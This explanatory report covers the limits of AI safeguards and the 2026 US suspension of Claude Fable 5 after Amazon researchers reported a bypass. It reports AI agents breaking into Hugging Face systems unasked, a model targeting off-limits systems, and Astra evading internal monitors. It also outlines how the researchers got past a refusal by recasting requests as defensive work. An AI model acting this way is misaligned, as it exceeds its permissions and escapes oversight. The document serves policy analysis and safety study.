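# Imperfect AI safeguards: residual risk and proportionate responses when red lines are crossed

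## Safeguards, jailbreaks and the risk that remains

An AI safeguard is any measure that keeps people from using a model's dangerous capabilities. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then write software, answer scientific questions and, with access to other programs, carry out long tasks on a computer. Much of what they do well can also be used for harm. A model that can help a company find and repair flaws in its software can also find those flaws for an intruder, and one that helps to design a medicine may help to design a toxin. Developers therefore put safeguards around their strongest models before releasing them, and some users look for ways around them. A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards.

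In June 2026 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, released one model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with much stricter safeguards, went to the general public. Less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Three days after the release, the US government, which had learned of a reported bypass, issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw both versions. No developer claims that its safeguards cannot be bypassed, so the order raised the question, for all developers, of what should happen when a bypass is reported.

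### The layers and their gaps

Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests, but it will still sometimes comply when a request is worded differently enough from those it met in training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), which describes how the company prepared GPT-6 Astra for release, reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests on OpenAI's own cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still answered about one in twelve of these requests, which were deliberate attempts to get around its refusals. New versions also don't always improve on earlier ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the September successors to the June models, reports that they gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models did.

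Classifiers are smaller AI systems, separate from the model, that check what a user asks and what the model answers, and block the exchange if it looks dangerous. Fable 5.1 checks in two stages. A probe, which reads the numerical states that the model computes while it works, screens all traffic with little extra computation, and a separate language model examines whatever the probe flags. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for this family of systems. The first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4% but added 23.7% to the computation required. The second adds about 1%, and testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours. These are a developer's figures for its own product. Classifiers can also let a dangerous request through (a false negative) or block a harmless one (a false positive).

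When a classifier fires, Fable 5 passes the request to a less capable model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. This makes false positives less disruptive than if the conversation ended. However, the fallback protects only against requests that the classifier detects, and the user still has access to everything the weaker model can do. Anthropic reasons that because its classifiers fired consistently across its cyber capability tests, Fable 5.1 gives no more help with such tasks than Opus 4.8 does. That reasoning covers the requests in those tests but not deliberate attempts to evade the classifiers, which Anthropic tested separately.

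Account controls let a developer reserve a capability for vetted organisations or set stricter limits for suspicious users, as OpenAI does for accounts it rates as higher risk. Their weakness is that it is hard to know who is using an account. Breaking into a network is a crime or a paid security test depending on who does it and with whose permission, and the text of a request is seldom enough to tell which. In a post on its cyber safeguards, Anthropic said it expected to block such work on Fable 5 until it had better ways to limit access to "known good actors".

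Monitoring comes later, when staff and automated systems search past conversations for patterns that no single exchange reveals, then close accounts or retrain the classifiers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, gives this monitoring as the reason the company keeps customers' Fable data for 30 days. An attacker who needs only an hour may have finished before anyone looks. Some developers also monitor the model's own conduct, but this can miss things too. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) concedes that Astra could sometimes evade internal monitors when testers told it to try.

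Developers stack these measures so that an attacker has to defeat all of them, an approach security engineers call defence in depth. If one layer misses one dangerous request in ten, and a second layer with unrelated weaknesses also misses one in ten, only one in a hundred gets past both. But real layers share weaknesses, since wording that disguises a request from the model may also disguise it from the classifier, so more than one in a hundred would get through. Still, Anthropic found that its probe and its external classifier tend to catch different things, which is some evidence that the second check catches requests the first would miss.

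### The safety margin and three kinds of failure

Anthropic deliberately gives its classifiers a safety margin, which means they block some requests that are probably harmless. For cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into four groups. Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders. High-risk dual use includes writing exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a flaw. Low-risk dual use includes finding flaws that other tools already find, and benign use covers work such as debugging. The classifiers are meant to block everything in the prohibited and high-risk groups. To make misses less likely, they also block a large share of the low-risk requests and some benign ones.

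A wide safety margin can disrupt harmless use. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that its writer was moved to a weaker model after asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" in its first week. Anthropic had revised the biology safeguards by August, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's own testing. In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1 but began to let all users search source code for vulnerabilities, so getting the model to find a flaw in source code could count as a bypass in June and as ordinary use in September.

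Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) separates failures by how far they reach past the boundary. Suppose a user gets the model to point out a flaw in a website's code that any common scanning tool would also report. This is a jailbreak because the classifier was set to block it but didn't. However, it reaches only into the safety margin and gives an attacker almost nothing.

A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one or a few of the things that the safeguards exist to prevent. For example, a prompt might produce a working exploit for one program but fail on every other. Anthropic rates these jailbreaks as typically low to moderate in severity because their narrowness limits the attacker. But a single output can be grave, and the company's draft severity scale allows a higher rating for even a narrow technique that uncovers an unknown critical flaw in widely used software.

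A universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks most of a class of blocked behaviour. A user who had one could get the model to write ransomware, hide it from antivirus software and prepare the messages that deliver it. Anthropic said at the end of June that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, and that testers were still looking.

People disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic's statement of 12 June used the term "non-universal", which covers both a harmless step into the margin and a working exploit. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have drawn useful material on cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives from Fable 5. A company spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak, because a true one would have to get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help. Anthropic's later posts count minor bypasses as jailbreaks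 too. The narrower definition suits a developer because it produces a shorter list of failures. A claim that a model has or has not "been jailbroken" therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition the speaker is using.

### Residual risk

In risk management, residual risk is the risk that remains after treatment, which means any measure taken to reduce a risk. A rough way to calculate it is to multiply the severity of each possible harm by its probability and add up the results. But a frequent nuisance and a very rare catastrophe can produce the same total, and few regulators would treat them alike.

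Safeguards act on both components, since a classifier makes an attack less likely to succeed and quick detection limits the damage if it does. A jailbreak can also make the model less capable. Anthropic found that under some jailbreaks a model's score on a test of expert-level science fell from 74% to as low as 32%. Other jailbreaks reduced performance much less, and the company called that variation concerning because attackers can look for techniques that preserve more of the model's ability.

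A low success rate per attempt can still mean a high risk over many attempts. At 4.4%, someone who made fifty independent attempts would have about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. Actual attempts are not independent, and fifty in a row ought to attract attention, so account controls and monitoring matter even with a good classifier.

Severity also depends on how much the jailbroken model adds to what an attacker could already do with other available tools. This difference is called capability gain, or uplift. In its statement of 12 June, Anthropic claimed that its layered defences made the risks of Fable 5 comparable to those of models already in use across the industry. This claim is relative, so it could be true even if the industry's existing level of risk were unacceptable.

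### Why developers do not promise perfect robustness

In the same statement, Anthropic wrote that it suspects perfect jailbreak resistance "is not currently possible for any model provider", and that someone will probably find universal jailbreaks in the future. On 30 June it used stronger wording, calling it "probably impossible" to make any model fully robust. Its September system card describes jailbreaking Fable 5.1 as extremely difficult, though not impossible. OpenAI says Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which is also not a guarantee.

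Anthropic has an obvious interest in saying that bypasses are unavoidable, because it is in dispute with a government over one. But it says it made the same point when it launched Fable 5, before the dispute began, and its test results are consistent with that claim. Outsiders found one universal jailbreak in the bug bounty on its first-generation classifiers, and the improved version still had a high-risk vulnerability.

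None of this is proof. The words "suspect", "currently" and "probably" mark generalisations from existing methods, which a better method could overturn. The claim also applies only to models that stay useful. A developer can always make a capability unreachable by not releasing the model, and Anthropic went some way towards that when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It is harder to let benign requests through while stopping dangerous ones that closely resemble them, because people keep rewording the dangerous ones to get past the safeguards.

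### Three kinds of red line

A red line is a limit, declared in advance, whose crossing is supposed to trigger a response. Some red lines concern a capability. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its internal rulebook for severe risks, a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a general goal. OpenAI judged that Astra met this standard. It delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, then released the model. Developers generally measure capability with the safeguards off, so a model can cross such a line before anyone outside the company has used it.

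Other red lines concern what the model does. OpenAI's agents crossed one during a security test when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No malicious user had asked them to. OpenAI later simulated that situation. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, targeted off-limits systems in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none.

A red line can also be set at actual harm. Anthropic's example of the most severe class of jailbreak is one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks. By then the need for a response is clear, but it comes too late to protect the first victims.

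A report of a jailbreak may cross any combination of these lines, as some invented cases show.

| Report | Capability line | Conduct line | Harm line |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user gets the model to find a flaw that ordinary scanners also find | No | No | No |
| A tester's bypass reveals that the model can exploit hardened systems unaided, which earlier tests had missed | Yes | No | No |
| A criminal uses a bypass to write malware, at a level of skill already known, and shuts down a bank | No | No | Yes |
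| A jailbroken agent shows an unsuspected level of skill, attacks systems that its user never named and cuts off a city's power | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A universal jailbreak might not cross any red line based on capability, conduct or harm. If a hired tester reports it in confidence, the developer has already declared the capability, and nobody has misused it, then the report reveals nothing new on any of the three, even though the safeguard that the release depended on has failed. A regime that wants to act at that point must either treat safeguard failure as a separate trigger or define its capability line by what the public can access.

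### The proportionality test

Courts in Germany, Canada, the European Union and elsewhere use a proportionality test to judge whether a public authority has gone too far. The test usually has four steps, though the wording varies. US courts do not apply it as a general test, but it partly overlaps with their strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored measure. Proportionality is therefore a way to reason about the American order against Fable 5, but it is not the law that governs the order.

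A regulator that learns of a narrow harmful jailbreak and considers ordering the model offline needs a legitimate aim, such as preventing cyberattacks. The order must also be suitable, meaning that it advances that aim. Capability gain matters here because withdrawing the model achieves little if attackers can get the same exploit from other models that remain on sale.

Next, the regulator must ask whether a milder measure would be enough, such as retraining a classifier, tightening account controls or removing one function. A milder measure will almost never remove as much risk as a shutdown, which prevents all use of the model, including misuse. It will often be enough if it only has to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, but someone must have decided what that level is.

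The last step is to strike a fair balance between the measure's benefits and its harms, including the harm to defenders who lose a tool for repairing their own systems. An intervention is proportionate when it is the least restrictive one that reduces the risk enough, and when that reduction justifies the harm it causes. By that standard, a shutdown over one exploit for one program would be hard to justify. A shutdown would be much easier to justify after a universal jailbreak of a model at OpenAI's Critical level, because misuse of such a model, even if unlikely, could do very great harm.

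## The 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic described the bypass that led to the order against Fable 5 as about as mild as a jailbreak can be, but the administration treated it as a threat to national security. The two sides agree on most of the dates and on roughly what the model did. Most reports of their conversations, however, rely on unnamed sources from one side or the other.

### From release to shutdown

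Anthropic released Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had told the government about the planned release several times and officials had not objected. A week before the release, an executive order had told federal agencies to set up a voluntary process for developers to share new models with the government before releasing them. The Decoder's *US government forces Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* notes that this process was apparently not yet in place.

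Officials already distrusted Anthropic. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled it a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on barring its models from autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a second dispute, over who could use the first Mythos model, which Anthropic had been offering to selected organisations since April. Citing The Washington Post, it reports that the administration approved a list of 111 organisations and then learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. Even before Fable 5 came out, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls.

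Researchers at Amazon tested Fable 5 in its first days, found a way past its safeguards and told Anthropic. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and also competes with it. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and the two spoke that day. People familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that Jassy also said he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other companies. Axios reports that at least five other companies called officials that evening and the next morning, but doesn't name them or say what they had found.

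At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, after hours of calls, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, Anthropic now needed a licence before giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model, and faced criminal and civil penalties if it failed to comply. Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

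The order also covered foreign nationals living in the United States, including those who worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone at about 10 p.m. Other Claude models stayed available. Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the result was close to what officials had wanted, since they had spent the day trying to get the company to withdraw Fable 5.

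Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but by Tuesday 16 June the talks had stalled. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Mythos 5 to return to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Foreign nationals who worked for those organisations or for Anthropic could use it too. Fable 5 remained under the order until 30 June, when the government lifted the controls on both models. The public regained access on 1 July.

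### What the Amazon researchers found

The Amazon report stayed private during the dispute, so the public had to rely on descriptions by people who had read it. Anthropic says in its 30 June post that the researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write a proof of concept, which is code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Anthropic's first description, on 12 June, was milder. It referred to "a small number of previously known, minor vulnerabilities" and did not mention an exploit. That omission was important because people familiar with Amazon's concerns said the concerns centred on the model's ability to write proofs of concept, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

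Anthropic gave the report to Katie Moussouris, the head of the security company Luta Security and a member of a technical advisory committee at the Commerce Department. She wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it. According to Moussouris, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, the researchers used open-source code with publicly recorded flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused at first. The researchers then asked for ordinary defensive work and, after several manual steps, obtained scripts for testing whether a repair had worked. Moussouris doesn't think this was a bypass, because defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day.

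The same script can be both a test of a repair and a proof of concept. One way to check a repair is to run the attack against the repaired software and confirm that it fails, and the same script may succeed against an unrepaired copy. Moussouris could therefore be describing the output as a test, while Amazon saw the same output as a worrying exploit. A proof of concept still usually needs much more work before it can get an intruder through a defended network.

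Anthropic then tested whether weaker models could do the same. It reports that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration. If this is right, the bypass let the researchers do almost nothing they couldn't have done with weaker models.

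The test supports Anthropic's case, but Anthropic ran it and didn't report in its post how many attempts each model needed or how much help each one had. BitsMinds, relaying TechCrunch, reports that 76 outside security professionals, among them Facebook's former chief security officer Alex Stamos, signed an open letter on 15 June asking the government to lift the order at once. They argued that other commercial and open models could reproduce the reported results. However, Moussouris says her colleagues had not read the Amazon report when they signed. Their letter is good evidence that these skills are common among current models, but it can't confirm Anthropic's comparison.

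Anthropic's comparison also covers only the results the researchers obtained. The flaws in their test code may have been easy ones, and the same technique might also work on harder ones, where Fable 5 could do things that Haiku 4.5 cannot. Anthropic says the technique did not expose any capability unique to Mythos-level models, but its post gives no results for harder targets.

Before Fable 5's release, the UK's AI Security Institute developed a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, cites Anthropic's model card for these results. Anthropic could still say that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but the institute's work suggests that the safeguards had weaknesses beyond the one Amazon reported.

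### What each side says happened on 12 June

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the administration and was previously its AI and crypto czar, argued its case in a post on X. According to Fortune (2026), he said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found the jailbreak, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused when the administration asked him to fix it or withdraw the model. Sacks said the administration then imposed the controls reluctantly, and he denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. He had previously accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to win regulation in its own favour.

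An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m., cited a "national security threat" without giving further details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. Anthropic's officials replied that the bypass was relatively simple, that other models could do the same, and that it did not reveal a flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. That evening the company said publicly that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

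In both accounts, the government asked Anthropic to act and the company kept the model online because it thought the finding was minor. The accounts differ mainly on whether Anthropic had a real chance to repair the fault. Sacks says it could choose a fix, while the company's source mentions only a demand to take the models down. Digital Today, relaying Politico, reports a request to withdraw them within 24 hours and says Amodei took about 75 minutes to come to the phone. If the deadline was 90 minutes, Anthropic would hardly have had time to retrain and test a classifier, so withdrawing the models would have been its only practical choice.

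A source familiar with the government's thinking accused Anthropic of a "lack of seriousness" and told Axios that the order would never have happened if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access when it first learned of it. That charge is hard to judge because neither company says in these reports when Amazon told Anthropic or what Anthropic did next. Fable 5 had been out for only two days when Jassy raised the matter with officials, so the delay cannot have been long.

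Amazon has said very little. A spokesperson said governments often ask the company for advice on security risks and that it doesn't share the details, so it is unclear whether Jassy wanted or expected export controls. Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review the evidence, and worked with Anthropic to draft a severity scale for jailbreaks.

The security professionals who signed the open letter objected that the order took the best models away from defenders. They also called Mythos-class models "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. This assessment helped Anthropic's case against the order, but it conflicts with the company's claim that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model. Anthropic reconciles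 its positions by saying that Fable 5's safeguards keep those unusual abilities out of reach, but the government doubted that they do.

Some opponents of the order shared that doubt. AI Village, a group that has run public tests of AI guardrails at the DEF CON hacking conference, accepts that determined attackers can get past guardrails and that their long-term protection is limited. Its *On Fable and Export Controls* nevertheless argues that the order did far more harm than good to cybersecurity.

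### What the government has put on record

The Commerce Department declined to comment when Bloomberg reported on the letter. It gave its fullest public explanation in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau that administers export controls, appeared before a House committee. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to.

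When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler pointed to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models. It is unclear what CAISI had concluded by 12 June, or whether it had examined the Amazon finding. The government had about a day between Jassy's call and the order, which is little time to reproduce a bypass and compare the results with other models. An evaluation of the model's general risks could have begun earlier.

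The only reported account of CAISI's view comes from Anthropic, which says CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the order and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought this of the original safeguards, its view is hard to reconcile with the order. But Anthropic had good reason to reassure customers when it published this claim, and it gave no test results. CAISI may not have been free to publish its own. *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*, from the Center for AI Safety, says officials had reportedly told CAISI to stop making its model evaluations public.

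The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order, which also covered Mythos 5, a model that did not depend on the safeguards Amazon's researchers had bypassed. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter, who said the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. No public evidence supports the suspicion. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic replied that the White House had not raised Chinese access in their conversations about the jailbreak. Still, concern about who was using Mythos would help explain both the scope of the order and the decision to restore that model first to a list of approved US organisations.

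Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat who accepts that some models may need export restrictions, asked whether hostility to Anthropic had played a part. The question is reasonable given the administration's poor relations with the company, but it has no published answer. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, so Anthropic was not the only company to face restrictions that month.

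### The terms of return

Before the government lifted the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier aimed at the behaviour in the Amazon report. The company says the classifier blocks that specific technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure does not measure how well the classifier handles other techniques, or variations designed to evade it.

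Anthropic's own tests also give reason to doubt that the classifier removed much risk. The requests it blocks still go to Opus 4.8, which could do the same things in those tests. The classifier would matter more if the technique could also have unlocked capabilities that Opus 4.8 lacks. Adding it did show that Anthropic could close a reported gap within weeks.

Anthropic says that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but it gives no figure. During the suspension, Moussouris had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour without weakening the model for defence. She underestimated how well Anthropic could block the reported technique, but she was right that the fix would make the model less useful for defence. After the models returned, she complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders from doing their work.

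Anthropic also made four commitments to the government:

- It will give designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- It will investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse quickly, notify the government and share new safeguards for independent testing.
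- It will set up teams for joint security research and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary industry standard for security and evaluation.

Some of these commitments continued work Anthropic was already doing with US agencies, and the company does not say which, if any, the government demanded. The commitments seem to have influenced the decision, though. In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick cited Anthropic's promise to work with the government on standards and releases, and said he had determined that appropriate safeguards were in place. He didn't specify the safeguards, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and he kept the right to change the licence requirements and the list of approved organisations. He was no more specific on 30 June, when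 he wrote on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests.

The commitments are voluntary, but Anthropic made them while the government was blocking its best models and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public. Kessler later told Congress that developers now knew his bureau had tools to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. It is uncertain whether the bureau had the legal power to do so in this case. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that it is unclear whether online access to a model counts as an export.

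### Facts and standards

Further evidence could settle some of this dispute. An independent laboratory could give the Amazon researchers' tasks to Fable 5 and to weaker models, compare the results, and try the technique on harder targets. The evidence so far favours Anthropic, and the officials who said the bypass unlocked dangerous capabilities have published nothing to support this claim. Records of the 12 June calls would show whether Anthropic had a real opportunity to repair the fault.

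The two sides would still disagree about what to compare Fable 5 with. Anthropic compares the output of the bypass with what people can get from other models. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar set by Mythos, and that any model at or above that level should go through the administration first. On that view, even a mild bypass is a warning, because the next one might give access to more of the powerful model's capabilities. This concern underlies the general argument for halting access, and the Haiku 4.5 results don't resolve it.

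Officials and Anthropic also disagreed about how strong safeguards have to be. Herrera and Nolan cite press accounts in which officials insisted on guardrails that nobody could bypass. Anthropic said that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the government applied the same standard to every developer. That is a fair objection to a rule covering every advanced model, but it overstates the effect of a rule covering only models at the level of Mythos. Officials eventually accepted imperfect safeguards, lifting the order while Anthropic was still saying that it expected people to find more jailbreaks.

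Someone has to decide what happens to a model while the facts are uncertain. The government imposed restrictions before working through the evidence with Anthropic, and defenders lost access to both models for two weeks or more. Anthropic wanted to keep Fable 5 available because nobody had shown the company a bypass that led to a harmful result. Keeping it available would have left the public exposed if the finding had proved worse than it looked. On 12 June there was no rule for deciding which of these risks to accept, and on 30 June Anthropic wrote that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak.

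## The case for halting access when a critical safeguard fails

Some people would fill that gap with a firm rule. It would apply when a developer itself calls a capability dangerous and only safeguards keep the public from using it. If someone proved that those safeguards had failed, access would stop until the developer showed that they worked again.

Anthropic offered Fable 5 to the public only because it believed that its safeguards kept the most dangerous abilities out of reach. If a bypass proves that belief wrong, a halt returns the model to where it was before release. On this argument, the regulator doesn't have to prove that harm will follow, because the burden of proof was always on the developer. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, which came out of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, also places the burden on developers. It asks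 them to demonstrate convincingly, through rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs, that their systems will not cross red lines.

David Sacks made a version of this case in June. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he said the guardrails were what separated a consumer product from the unrestricted cyber capabilities of Mythos. He added that Anthropic itself had lobbied for governments to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon, and that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is hard to call anything but serious. He wanted the restriction to end once Anthropic patched the flaw. If Anthropic is right that the bypass never reached those capabilities, Sacks was wrong about Fable 5, but halting access until the flaw is patched could still be right for a bypass that does reach them.

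### Acting before the severity is known

Halting access can prevent harm that can't be undone, such as a model giving someone working instructions for a toxin, and the developer can restore access within hours. Suppose, hypothetically, that a two-week suspension costs users $1 billion and that misuse during those weeks could do $1 trillion of damage. The suspension is worth its cost if it lowers the probability of that misuse by more than 0.1 percentage points. Officials who can't rule out a risk of that size have reason to suspend access first and investigate afterwards. However, by the same reasoning, a large enough imagined harm would justify never releasing the model, so the argument holds only if there is some evidence that the bypass has raised the risk.

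One bypass is also evidence of others. If a small team found a way through within days, a determined attacker may already have another. How much this should worry a regulator depends on what they expected. Suppose a regulator thinks the safeguards are equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a week of testing would turn up a universal jailbreak in 1% of strong systems and 50% of weak ones. If testers find one in the first week, the regulator should be about 98% sure the safeguards are weak. A narrow jailbreak should barely change the initial 50% estimate, because testers find those in strong systems too.

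Developers have a financial reason to call any bypass minor. Techzine, a technology news site, pointed out in June that Anthropic was about to go public and that investors had always assumed AI models would keep improving. The company may still have been right about the Amazon finding, but officials could hardly rely on its word alone, and they had no quick way to check. Fortune (2026) describes a rapid series of calls on 12 June, after which the two sides disagreed about severity as much as before. A public laboratory with access to other models could probably have compared them within a day or two, so this part of the argument would weaken if governments prepared for such cases.

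A firm rule should also be harder to bargain away than an official's judgement, and harder to abuse. When every suspension depends on an official's opinion, a developer can lobby that official, and an official who dislikes the developer can use their discretion against it. On the day of the order, Anthropic said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, provided they use a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A strict rule could meet that description, though Anthropic rejects a rule that a narrow jailbreak would trigger.

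However, the bargaining may move to the definitions. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, agreed with Moussouris that it was absurd to call the Amazon finding a jailbreak. To settle such arguments, a rule would need a test that an outside laboratory can apply the same way every time. For example, the laboratory might check whether the reported technique produces several outputs from a list the regulator drew up in advance.

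### The campaign for binding red lines

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* is the best-known attempt to take such decisions away from developers. Two research and advocacy groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched it in September 2025 to ask governments to agree on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief information security officer, Jason Clinton.

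The campaign notes that OpenAI's framework required the company to halt further development of a model at the Critical cyber level until it had specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI wrote that rule, and when Astra reached the Critical level, OpenAI also judged whether its safeguards were good enough. The campaign wants a treaty instead, with national regulators to license advanced systems and punish violations. An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could check compliance.

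The organisers do not endorse particular red lines, but one of their examples would ban the deployment of AI systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction. Another would ban the "uncontrolled release" of agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure. These examples leave open how to treat a model that has such abilities but also has safeguards against their use. If the release counts as controlled only because of those safeguards, then a bypass means the model crosses the red line, and the ban works as a rule for halting access.

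The campaign hoped that states would endorse the first red lines at a summit in India in February 2026, and that a UN dialogue in Geneva would define verifiable red lines in July. A General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement would then allow treaty negotiations to begin. By the summer its organisers reported six workshops in five countries, where the same concerns kept coming up, including mass-casualty weapons and offensive cyber capabilities. Governments moved more slowly. The campaign had also hoped to work through countries in the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's framework for advanced AI, but the US think tank Brookings reports that the G7 leaders' texts in June did not mention the process.

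In September Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, was still asking "where is the action?" He called AI too powerful if it escapes its testing environment or blackmails developers to avoid being switched off (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, 22 leaders signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway initiated and the president's office in Helsinki published. The leaders asked UN members to explore an institution that could, among other things, bring states together when a model crosses a capability threshold. The call is not binding and sets no thresholds, and the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the first signatories (Hindustan Times, 2026, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*).

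A meeting in Paris on 9 November came closer to the idea of a halt. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), developers who signed the resulting Paris Call promised to create ways to interrupt their models. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the participants. But the French presidency's communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes. A developer can therefore keep its promise by building a way to interrupt its models without agreeing when to use it.

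On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to begin discussing a common framework for managing AI risk. Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* quotes his technology envoy saying the framework is not a treaty or a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Five weeks before the Global Call's deadline, governments had produced several appeals but none of the binding international red lines the Call had asked for.

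AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin civil rights group, thinks a global agreement is the wrong place to start. Its director, Matthias Spielkamp, told reporters that negotiations would take years while companies carried on as before, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. He wants existing laws enforced now and executives threatened with prison. Negotiating a global halting rule would cause the same delay, but a government can adopt one for its own market without a treaty. Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados said that the power to switch a system off should be a condition of buying it. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept the Paris principles before entering a market, as dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports.

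### The comparison with the Boeing 737 MAX

The day after the Barbados summit, Guterres told the Security Council that people trust aviation because governments held its makers to account, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). In one well-known case, aviation regulators halted the use of a product before they fully understood its fault.

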